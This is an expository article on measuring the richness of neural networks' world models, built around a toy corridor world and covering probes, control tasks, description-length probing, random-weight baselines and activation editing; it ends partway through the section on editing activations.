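# Measuring the richness of a neural network's world model: structural depth, causal reach, memory, counterfactual flexibility and compositional generalisation

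## What a world model is and what would make one rich

A world model is a structure inside a system, such as a neural network or an animal's brain, that corresponds to the states of some world outside the system. In a stronger sense of the term, it also predicts how actions change that world. The idea comes from psychology, where Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind carries small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Neuroscientists later found cells in rats' brains that act as a kind of map for navigation. In artificial intelligence, the "world" may be a board game, the streets of a city, a physics simulator or the people and objects in a story.

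Two networks can both contain a world model but differ greatly in what it captures. One may track only where objects are now, while the other also captures what would happen if they were moved, perhaps several moves ahead. The second model seems richer, but "richer" has no agreed meaning, so much of the work of measuring richness is deciding what the word should cover.

### A corridor with a lever and a gate

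A very small world can introduce the vocabulary. A walker stands in one of four cells in a row, numbered 0 to 3, and can move left, move right or press. Cell 0 contains a lever, and pressing there toggles a gate between cells 2 and 3. Pressing in any other cell does nothing. A move into a closed gate or an end wall leaves the walker in place. The walker sees only the number of its current cell, so it can't see the gate, even from cell 2 or 3.

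The *state* of a world is everything about it at one moment that matters for what can happen next. In the corridor this comes to two facts, the walker's cell and the position of the gate. The number of times the walker has pressed the lever is not part of the state, since only the gate's present position affects the future. Four cells and two gate positions give eight combinations, of which seven are reachable: the lever is at the far end from cell 3, so the gate cannot close while the walker is there. (A walker that started in cell 3 behind a closed gate would be in the eighth state, and would never get out.)

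An *observation* is what a system receives from the world, which here is a cell number. There are only four observations for the seven states. Observing "cell 3" shows that the gate is open, because the walker can be there only if it is, but each of the other three observations fits two states. Researchers call this partial observability.

An *action* is a choice that can change the state, and a *transition* is a step from one state to another under an action, with its probability. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes that probability as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the chance of each next state given the current state and the action. In the corridor every such probability is 0 or 1. Seven states and three actions make 21 transitions, and these are the whole of the corridor's dynamics:

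| Current state | left | right | press |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 0, gate closed | no change | cell 1, closed | cell 0, open |
| cell 1, gate closed | cell 0, closed | cell 2, closed | no change |
| cell 2, gate closed | cell 1, closed | no change | no change |
| cell 0, gate open | no change | cell 1, open | cell 0, closed |
| cell 1, gate open | cell 0, open | cell 2, open | no change |
| cell 2, gate open | cell 1, open | cell 3, open | no change |
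| cell 3, gate open | cell 2, open | no change | no change |

Nine of the 21 leave the state unchanged. Two others, the presses in cell 0, change the state but not what the walker sees, and these two make this small world awkward to learn. A complete table of this kind can serve as a *reference world*, a known system to compare with a network's world model.

A single observation may not determine the state, so a system has to use its history. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) writes this history as hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), the alternating record of observations and actions. The system compresses the record into an internal or "latent" state, zₜ = φ(hₜ), and a world model learns how that state changes under action, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ). Suppose two walkers both begin in cell 0 with the gate closed. One presses and then steps right, while the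 other just steps right. Both now see "cell 1". If φ assigns the same latent state to both histories, the model has lost the information about the gate's state and cannot recover it from the observation alone.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. A representation of the current state has to be in the activations, because the parameters normally don't change from one input to the next.

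Suppose that a network receives corridor histories and predicts the next cell. To find out whether it tracks the gate, a researcher can run it on many histories, record the activations, and train a *probe* on them. A probe is a simple function that reads a feature of the world, here "open" or "closed", from a network's activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the probe is typically linear (a weighted sum of the activations), though some researchers allow it one or two hidden layers. This restriction matters because a large, powerful probe could itself compute whether the gate is open from any trace of past moves in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

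A probe can accurately read information that the network does not use. An *activation intervention* tests whether the network uses it. The researcher changes the network's internal values during a run, for instance so that the probe's reading flips from "closed" to "open", and checks whether the output changes as the world model predicts. If the walker is in cell 2 and the action is "right", the predicted next cell should change from 2 to 3.

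Li and colleagues give an example of why researchers need to show that a network depends on a feature, as well as read the feature out. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose activation was an excellent guide to whether the reviewer was pleased. One can regard that neuron as a tiny model of the writer's state of mind. Later work raised questions about what part the neuron plays in the network's predictions, but the results were unclear.

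### A weak sense and a strong sense

Researchers use "world model" inconsistently. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no precise definition, and Oh complains that it covers both explicit models of how an environment changes and, more loosely, any internal representation that captures predictive regularities. Separating two senses of the term clears up most of the confusion.

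In the weak sense, a network has a world model if it represents the current state of the world. Li and colleagues deliberately use this sense, which does not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions, but they set formal criteria to exclude trivial cases. They insist that the model be internal. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

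In the strong sense, a world model also predicts the effects of actions. Kim's definition uses this sense, requiring the latent state to summarise more than the current observation, change over time in a way that predicts or constrains what comes next, and reflect the consequences of an agent's actions. The term also usually has this sense in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. There, an agent uses its world model to try out actions in simulation before taking them.

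Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a finer scale, which Melanie Mitchell illustrates with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The lowest level is a lookup table of memorised answers. A map is better because a reader can use it to find which planet is closest to the Sun, but it doesn't show where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, does show this, but it can't show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. That requires a simulator that includes the forces.

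The line between the weak and strong senses is not entirely sharp. In the corridor the gate is invisible, so a network can keep its record of the gate up to date only if it has learned something about what pressing does. It might still be unable to work out the effect of a press that nobody has made yet, which would make it somewhat better than a map but much worse than a simulator.

### Three levels of causal question

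The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Oh uses to describe what a world model can support. Association is about which things occur together. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that x has been observed, such as the probability of a disease given a symptom. Intervention is about the effects of actions. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone brings x about, such as the probability that a headache will go away if the person takes an aspirin. A counterfactual is about what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen. P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have followed from x when x′ and y′ in fact occurred, such as the probability that a headache that went away after an aspirin would have lasted without it.

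The corridor illustrates the difference between association, intervention and counterfactuals. Seeing the walker in cell 3 is conclusive evidence that the gate is open, which is an association. Intervening by lifting the walker over a closed gate and into cell 3 would not open the gate. Suppose that the walker starts in cell 0, with no information about the gate, and plans to press once and then go right three times. The plan leads to cell 3 if the gate was closed and to cell 2 if it was open, so the outcome can't be predicted. Suppose instead that the walker goes right three times without pressing and ends in cell 2. The failed third step shows that the gate was closed, so the walker would have reached cell 3 if it had pressed once before setting out. This counterfactual has a definite answer, unlike the plan, because it uses evidence from what actually happened.

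### Five dimensions of richness

With these terms in place, richness divides into five abilities that one can test against a reference world.

*Structural depth* is how many states the model correctly distinguishes, and how many levels of hidden structure behind the observations. A network that distinguishes only the four visible cells has less structural depth than one that distinguishes all seven states.

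*Causal reach* is how far ahead and how accurately the model captures the effects of actions. When the walker presses in cell 0 and then walks right, the press has no visible effect until the fourth action, at the gate. A model that is accurate for only three steps will miss that effect.

*Memory* is how much the model retains of the past that matters for prediction, and for how long. For example, if the walker shuttles between cells 0 and 1 a hundred times and presses now and then, a network that started with information about the gate needs to retain only the walker's current position and whether the number of presses so far is odd or even.

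*Counterfactual flexibility* is the ability to work out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, or what follows if a rule of the world changes. The walker stopped at the closed gate is an example of the first kind. To test the second, one could move the lever to cell 1 and check whether the network's predictions change where they should and stay the same elsewhere.

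*Compositional generalisation* is making correct predictions about new combinations of parts and rules that the model learned separately. Suppose every training run ends as soon as the walker reaches cell 3, so the training data never includes a step left from there. The data does include cell 3, and it includes steps left elsewhere in the corridor that undo a completed step right. A network that combines the two will predict that a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 2.

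The five properties are not independent. A network that fails to retain whether it has pressed the lever will also merge states that differ only in the gate and mispredict the third step to the right, so one defect can lower three scores. The properties are still worth separating because the remedies differ and a network may pass one test while failing another.

Parameter count would be much easier to obtain than any of this, but it measures only capacity, which can go to waste. However many parameters it has, a network could store the corridor's 21 transitions as unrelated facts and match the table perfectly. Another could store the rules about walls, lever and gate. Their predictions would differ only on transitions missing from training, and a larger network would not necessarily get those right. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) describes next-state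 prediction experiments in which networks of 0.33 to 10 million parameters fitted every observed transition but recovered almost none of the unseen ones that followed from them. Larger networks may well have richer world models on average, but parameter count does not show whether a particular network has one.

### No common scale

No established scale combines the five dimensions, and different fields measure them separately. Interpretability researchers study the insides of networks and probe them for states. Reinforcement learning researchers study what an agent must capture about its actions to reach its goals. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). Researchers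 who build video world models, which generate footage in response to controls, have benchmarks for memory. The relevant theory for counterfactuals comes from causal inference. The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses that different internal models can fit the same observations perfectly and give quite different counterfactual predictions, so no amount of ordinary prediction testing can distinguish them.

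In one attempt at a common language, a team led by Ilka Diester at the University of Freiburg published a formal description of internal world models in *Neuron* to help compare those of humans, animals and AI systems. A shared description does not yet provide a shared unit of measurement, and *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) calls the evaluation of world models an unresolved challenge.

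Even within one dimension, a single score would hide the fact that models can rank differently on different measures. *WorldMemBench* (2026) evaluates nine video world models. One of them, HY-WorldPlay, came first on all seven measures of static memory, which concern whether people, objects and surroundings persist, but scored substantially below two of the others on dynamic memory. In *Echo-Memory* (2026), one model was better at reproducing recorded footage along a given camera path, while another with the same underlying network and training set-up was better at preserving a scene after the camera had turned away and come back.

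Kim draws a similar conclusion on theoretical grounds and compares methods along seven axes, including prediction, planning, memory and causal or counterfactual support. He also argues that preserving more information makes a latent state better only if its purpose requires that information. For example, a controller for a walker that never leaves cells 0 and 1 has no use for the gate. This objection to richness seems right about usefulness, so a measurement should state which reference world and which distinctions it covers. Richness can still be measured once those are settled. The five results are best reported side by side as a *profile*, without a total.

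### Related terms in theories of consciousness

Similar vocabulary appears in the separate literature on active inference, a theory that living systems perceive and act so as to minimise surprise, meaning improbable observations. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, proposes that mind arises when a system's inferences have "temporal thickness or counterfactual depth". He argues that because the consequences of an action come after it, a system can infer them only if it has a model of the future. On his account, a person, who plans, is conscious, but a virus, which responds adaptively without such a model, is not. Safron (2020), in *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness*, likewise associates active inference with "temporal depth and counterfactual richness", and adds the requirement that the world model be coherent in space, time and cause.

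The resemblance to the five dimensions is loose. Temporal thickness extends into the past as well as the future, so it covers some of memory along with causal reach. "Counterfactual" in this literature often refers to the outcomes of actions a system might yet take, which belong mostly to intervention in Pearl's scheme. A high score on any of the five dimensions would not show that a network is conscious unless one had already accepted a theory of this kind.

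Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *'Seeing the Dark'*, distinguish the temporal thickness of planning from the hierarchical depth of perception. Temporal thickness is how far into the future and the past a system can project its own course of action. Hierarchical depth means that higher levels of a model represent more abstract features of the world, which stay stable for longer. A system might represent abstract, slowly changing facts about its surroundings and still be unable to plan more than a step ahead. A neural network like this would score well on structural depth but poorly on causal reach.

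## Choosing what to measure the model against

To measure richness, a researcher must first choose a reference world, then decide which of its features the network should capture and whether to look for them in the network's behaviour or its activations. Researchers who choose differently may not be able to compare their results. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a vision researcher who judges a world model by how good its generated frames look, and a reinforcement learning researcher who judges one by whether it helps an agent with its task.

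Good-looking frames are a poor guide to whether a model has the dynamics right. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* distinguishes errors of appearance, such as blurred textures, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. A sharp video can still contain errors of dynamics, so the model has to be compared with the states and transitions of a world as well as its appearance.

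### The reference world and its features

The right reference world depends on the network's data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Their reference world is a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each state combines the taxi's current intersection with its destination, because every sequence of directions starts by naming the ride's origin and destination and may end only at the destination. With one extra state for a finished ride, this makes about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues also had to count some real intersections as several, because a turn may be legal for drivers arriving from one street but not from another. They left out traffic lights and other cars, which don't affect whether the next direction is legal.

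The measurer then chooses which features of that world to look for. One could test whether a taxi network represents the current intersection, the destination or both. In the corridor, testing for the walker's cell is very different from testing for the gate.

### Two routes to a simplified world

Li and colleagues build these choices into a definition, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room. The room is the world, W. An observation function, α, turns the state of the world into the network's input, X, here a camera image. The network, f, turns X into an output, Y, which here drives the motors. To examine the network's internal activations, one splits it at some layer into two parts, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ runs first and f₂ runs on its result. The activations at the split are Z.

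The world model, M, is a simplified version of the world, such as the cleaner's position on a floor plan. There are two routes to it. A person could look at the room and mark the position on the plan, and Li and colleagues call this modelling function φ₁. Alternatively, one could take the camera image, run the first half of the network and apply a probe, g, to the activations. The activations contain the world model if both routes give the same answer:

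φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The table shows how the definition applies to a network that predicts the walker's next cell in the corridor and to the sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues found in a network trained on Amazon reviews.

| Symbol | Meaning | Corridor network | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | the world | a run so far, including the gate | reviewers and their feelings |
| α | how the world becomes data | recording cells and actions | writing and collecting reviews |
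| X | input | the record, with the next action | the text of a review |
| Z | activations at the cut | activations of a middle layer | activations of the neurons |
| g | probe | a weighted sum of activations | the value of one neuron |
| M | simplified world | gate open or closed | the writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | modelling function | checking the gate | a person's judgement of the review |
| Y | output | next cell | next character |

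Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Otherwise, one could pick any g, define φ₁ to match its output, and call the result a world model. A linear probe meets this requirement for g. It is harder to say what counts as simple for φ₁, because often nobody can describe W mathematically. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand. They concede that this class is vague, but it lets researchers use φ₁ without writing out W in full. For example, we can know which digit each person meant to draw in a collection of handwritten digits without having a formula for how they drew it.

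The cut has to be complete, or information could flow around it. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a complete cut includes the chosen layer's activations for every piece of the input text.

The two routes will rarely agree perfectly, and researchers differ on how much agreement is enough. Some accept accuracy that is well above chance but far from perfect. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable evidence that a network does more than memorise superficial statistics, but the world model then explains only part of what the network does. The rest may come from brittle rules of thumb, which later researchers found in Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

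### Excluding trivial cases

A network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. The world model should be *learned*, which means that no function as simple as the probe can read M directly from the input. In the corridor the walker's current cell fails this condition, because it is just the last observation. The gate passes. Suppose that every run starts in cell 0 with the gate closed, and that the walker spends two turns there, each time either pressing or bumping into the left-hand wall. Of the four possible histories, the two with exactly one press leave the gate open. No weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off separates those two from the other two. If a linear probe on the activations does separate them, the first half of the network must have computed something. (Even a network with random weights might do this, which is one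 reason why probes need controls.)

This condition is hard to meet with language data. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and a direction in the space of those numbers may correspond to gender, or to the relation between a country and its capital. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other already have roughly the same structure, so it need not come from elaborate learning. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that language models contain linear representations of places and dates, but Li and colleagues say it would take more work to establish that these are learned.

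More recent results strengthen the doubt. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced much of the earlier result by predicting the same places' coordinates and historical figures' years of death from static embeddings, which give a word the same numbers in every context. The language models did better on several tasks, sometimes by a lot. Where the researchers could examine this advantage, it came mostly from putting people in the right century and places in the right country, not from the finer ordering that a timeline or map would provide. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation. How often two place names or two dates occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in space or time, and this is enough to produce map-like sheets for places and circles for cyclical time.

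A language model's input is a passage of text, not a table of counts from its whole training set, so the network must have learned those counts during training. It may also use the resulting map in its computations. Even so, the findings show that reading a map out of a network's activations is weak evidence that the network has captured more than word statistics.

A theorem by Floris Takens implies a similar difficulty for physical systems. Suppose a system's state consists of n numbers that change by a smooth rule, and an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings contains a smooth, reversible copy of the entire state. A pendulum's state is its angle and its speed, so five readings would be enough. A network that has learned to predict the next reading may have the full state in its activations, but finding it there doesn't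 show that the network inferred it, because the input already contained a copy. In the corridor, no window of fixed length is always enough to recover the state, because a walker can press once and then move between cells 0 and 1 until the press falls outside the window.

The world model should also be *emergent*, meaning that an equally simple function can't read it from the output. Training a network to report whether the gate is open almost forces it to represent the gate in its activations. Training it to predict the next cell does not, because when the walker is in cell 0 and about to step right, the correct prediction is "cell 1" whether the gate is open or closed. Li and colleagues use "emergent" in this sense, while other researchers use it for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

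A network might contain a world model that is both learned and emergent but never use it, so Li and colleagues also ask whether the model is *causal*. In the strongest case, M determines the output completely, meaning there is a function φ₂ such that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. They think this may be achievable in networks for small artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face, but that nobody is likely to find a complete world model inside ChatGPT.

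In the weaker case, M determines only some aspect of the output, and that aspect must vary. For example, Radford and colleagues fixed the value of the sentiment neuron while the network generated text. Human judges rated the text as negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. The neuron influences the tone without determining the next character. Li and colleagues recommend testing the relation on activations that no ordinary input produces. This matters because, on ordinary runs, anything that merely accompanies the feature would seem to predict the output equally well.

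Even a causal world model may be *local*, meaning that it holds for only part of the world. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas tuned a language model for a narrow domain, gave it descriptions of actions in that domain, and found internal representations of the resulting situation. There was no evidence that these representations explained anything when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If so, anyone who reports a score for a language model should always name the domain it covers.

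### Behaviour or internals

A perfect score on a task does not satisfy this definition. Besides the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, Li and colleagues give the reason that disputes about world models are about how systems work, especially whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike those in the test.

Vafa and colleagues define success by behaviour. They say a network has recovered a world if, after any valid sequence, it can generate exactly the continuations that the world allows. It doesn't matter how the network does this, so a complete lookup table would pass.

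Their taxi networks show why one might prefer such a definition. The networks' top choice for the next direction was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours, replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. A network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 66% when each step had a 1% chance of a detour, and 6% when that chance was 10%. Tests based on distinguishing sequences also showed that the networks' maps were incoherent, which matters more to a passenger than the probe's accuracy.

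The lookup-table objection is strongest for small worlds. Tic-tac-toe ends within nine moves, so a table can list every game. A run in the corridor can go on forever, so no finite table can list every history. A finite system that was right about every run would have to treat many histories alike, and it could safely do so only when they led to the same state, which is very close to tracking the state. But nobody can test infinitely many runs, so memorisation can still explain a good score on any actual test.

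A bad score is harder to explain away, because it shows that the network's behaviour does not fit the reference world. The activations may still contain an accurate record of the state, since the second half of the network may rely on rules of thumb instead. The taxi probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the network had a causal world model, because reading out the intersection is only part of Li and colleagues' test. Someone deciding whether to rely on a network in new conditions should therefore start with its behaviour. Working out why it failed, or whether a success is likely to last, requires looking at the activations.

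### When nobody can write the world down

Vafa and colleagues' method requires a world with finitely many states and fixed, known rules, which they consider its main limitation. Li and colleagues' definition can work with human labels alone, but someone must still know the right label. Neither helps much with a question like "How long will 25 deliveries in downtown San Francisco take?", whose answer depends on assumptions about traffic and parking.

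Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, propose measuring consistency instead. They treat the user's purpose as the hidden state, which the model must infer from the words of the prompt. The model should give the same distribution of answers to two prompts with the same purpose, and different distributions if the purposes differ. Before comparing the distributions, an evaluator converts the answers into values, so that "three" and "3" count as the same.

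The measure splits the variance of the answers into three parts. Let v be the value of an answer, rescaled so that its total variance is 1, I the purpose and p the particular prompt:

- purpose: Var(E[v | I]), how far the average answer moves when the purpose changes
- wording: E[Var(E[v | p] | I)], how far it moves between different wordings of one purpose
- randomness: E[Var(v | p)], how much answers to an identical prompt vary

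Suppose two wordings of a question about 5 deliveries get average answers of 1 and 3 hours, and two wordings of a question about 25 deliveries get 5 and 7 hours. The averages for the two purposes are 2 and 6, which have a variance of 4. The wordings add a variance of 1. If repeated answers to each prompt also have a variance of 1, the total is 6, and the shares are 67% for purpose, 17% for wording and 17% for randomness. The randomness share includes random sampling, the model's uncertainty about the answer and how open the question is, so a high value is not always a fault.

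Kunievsky and Evans later revised the paper for a 2026 conference under the title *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. The questions call for numerical estimates in five domains: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question has 12 versions with different purposes. They had GPT-4.1 translate each prompt through a chain of other languages and back into English, and kept ten paraphrases of each. Two people checked a sample of 200 paraphrases. One judged that 95% had kept the original meaning, and the other 91%. Three LLaMA models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Gemma models (12 and 27 billion) gave about 1.77 million usable answers.

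Purpose accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two small LLaMA models and about 50% in the three larger models. Size mattered much less among the larger models, where the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did almost as well as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. The largest LLaMA had the highest purpose share in health and transportation, while the larger Gemma led in the other three domains. Kunievsky and Evans warn against treating these results as a scaling law, because the models also differ in design and training.

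In the earlier version of the paper, Kunievsky and Evans asked models how many 10-foot trucks one would need for 150, 500 or 1,000 moving boxes. The number of boxes explained 80.5% of the variance in the 70-billion-parameter model's answers but only 2.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model's. It is fair to compare models on the same question this way, but risky to compare across questions, because the purpose share also depends on how different the chosen purposes are. If the question had been about 150, 151 and 152 boxes, even an ideal model would have had a purpose share near zero.

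Larger models were also more sensitive to wording. When the larger Gemma estimated how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends on coordinating events, some wordings drew answers of around 40 hours and others 60 to 80, and wording accounted for 69% of the variance. Dividing the purpose share by the sum of the purpose and wording shares gives a ratio that ignores randomness. The two smallest models score highest on this ratio (in the earlier version, with different questions, the largest model usually did). Their high scores are misleading, because a model whose answers hardly respond to the prompt will hardly respond to its wording either. Kunievsky and Evans therefore combine the ratio, R, with the purpose share, S, in an index, 2RS/(R + S), which is high only when both are high, and the larger models score better on it.

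None of these numbers shows that a model is right. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020. It may give the same outdated answer about 2023 however one phrases the question. A corridor network that always reported "open" for a closed gate and "closed" for an open one could have a purpose share of 100%. The measure also compares only averages and variances, so it can miss a change of wording that alters the spread of the answers but not their average. It does not test predictions about the effects of actions. In the revised paper, Kunievsky and Evans say that it covers only one property of a world model, recognising the hidden state.

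With an answer key, the measurement can include correctness. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a similar split but applies it to whether each answer is right, so the three parts are the difficulty of the question, sensitivity to the prompt, and variation from run to run. This would expose the model with the outdated economic data, but it can't be used for the delivery question, which has no single right answer.

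## Reading a world model inside a network: probes, interventions and controls

When the reference world supplies the true state at every step, as the corridor does, a researcher can look for that state in the network's activations. The two main methods are probes and activation interventions. Either can give a false positive, so both need controls.

### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for the gate, a researcher records the activations, h, of one layer at the end of several thousand corridor histories and takes the correct labels from the simulator. A linear probe then computes

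p(open | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on new histories. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for each layer, because a feature may appear only after several layers of computation.

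A probe can score well on whether the gate is open even if the network has not tracked the gate. Suppose the gate is closed in 70% of the test histories, and it is open with the walker in cell 3 in another 10%. A probe that reads only the current cell, and answers "open" in cell 3 and "closed" everywhere else, will score 80%.

A powerful probe can also compute a property that the network itself does not compute. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that such a probe can learn any task if it has enough training data and the activations preserve the whole input.

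### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the same probe a task that it can only memorise. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probed it for the part of speech of each word in a text, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept it wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might be a verb throughout. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They define

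selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point but removed most of the selectivity. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

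A control task for the corridor could give each of the 243 possible sequences of the last five actions a random label, "open" or "closed". The right control depends on what a probe might exploit. If every run starts with the gate closed, for example, the gate will be open more often later on, and a probe could gain accuracy by reading the step number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in two language models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched into a run, and earlier states succeed more often than later ones. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that reads only the position does equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

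*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the feature. This may be right, but high selectivity doesn't show that the network computed the feature, because comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels doesn't test whether a probe could have read the feature from the raw input.

The control task also has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tagging is quite unlike natural language, because the task allows "love" to be a noun or a verb but never both, and that the ideal way to solve it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong answer. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's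 other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

### Description length

Instead of limiting a probe's size in advance, one can charge for it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a trained probe, the labels cost

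−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, where yᵢ is the label that goes with activations hᵢ. Confident, correct predictions are therefore cheap. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the full cost has to include it. This total is the description length, and it is high if the probe is inaccurate or if it is complicated.

The "online" version charges for the probe indirectly. Alice sends the first t₁ labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each when there are K classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue:

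L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 gate labels and Alice sends the first 100 uncompressed, which takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on them gives each remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take about 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the labels were coin flips, the first 100 would not help predict the rest, and the total would stay at about 1,000.

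The "variational" version charges for the probe's weights explicitly. It treats them as uncertain, with a distribution α agreed in advance and a distribution β after training:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

The first term measures how far training had to move the distribution of weights from the agreed one. The expectation is over weights drawn from β.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. The codelengths here are for the online version, in thousands of bits:

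| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Codelength, real | Codelength, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but its description length is far longer for the random tags. Comparing accuracies at this layer gave the wrong result for eight of ten probe designs, while comparing description lengths gave the right result for all ten. The variational version also prunes unnecessary neurons from the probe. There, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

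Selectivity and description length can disagree about which layer is best. Hewitt and Liang found the second layer of ELMo more selective than the first (31.4 against 26.0), whereas description length favours the first. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise random tags. Selectivity thus penalises a layer for retaining the raw input alongside the feature. Retaining the input does not make a world model any poorer, so description length seems the better guide when comparing layers.

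### An untrained network as baseline

One can also keep the probe and replace the network with a copy whose weights are random. An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so whatever a probe reads from it must come from the input, the architecture or the probe itself. The quantity of interest is

gain = accuracy on the trained network − accuracy on the untrained network

The random-weight baseline can be surprisingly high. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, if we ignore rounding. Random layers therefore preserve the information in the input in scrambled form, and a probe may be able to recover it.

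Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's embedding layer with random ones and probed both versions for seven linguistic features. For parts of speech, accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online codelength rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The trained network had the shorter description length in almost every comparison. The exception was coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at the second layer, where the random network had a slightly shorter variational code but not a shorter online code. Both codes are therefore worth computing when the difference between networks is small.

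In the corridor example, suppose a probe reads the gate with 95% accuracy from the trained network and 90% from an untrained copy. Training then accounts for at most five percentage points of the probe's accuracy. Even a large gain would not show whether the network uses the information.

### Editing the activations

A linear probe suggests an obvious way to test use. The probe answers "open" when w · h + b is positive, so one can reverse its reading by replacing h with

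h′ = h − 2 [(w · h + b) / (w · w)] w

and letting the rest of the network run as usual. This moves the activations along the probe's own direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

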